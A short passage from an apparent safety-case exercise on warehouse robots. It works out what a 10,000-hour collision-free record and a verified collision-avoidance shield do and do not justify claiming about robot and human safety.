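9. What does the operating record add? The robots have run for 10,000 hours in total without a collision. If hours are independent and equally risky, this supports a limit of 0.0003 collisions per hour with 95% confidence. The fleet runs 480,000 robot-hours a year, so the record cannot rule out 144 collisions a year.

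If the code matches the theorem, these answers let the company claim that its shield never orders two robots into the same cell or makes them swap cells. To claim that the robots never touch one another, it would also have to make the cells wider than 1.14 metres, wait for each robot to confirm that it has left a cell, and send remote control and recovery commands through the shield. A claim about people would need a check that starts braking more than 2 metres away, plus an allowance for delay and walking speed, and evidence that the sensors detect people at that distance.
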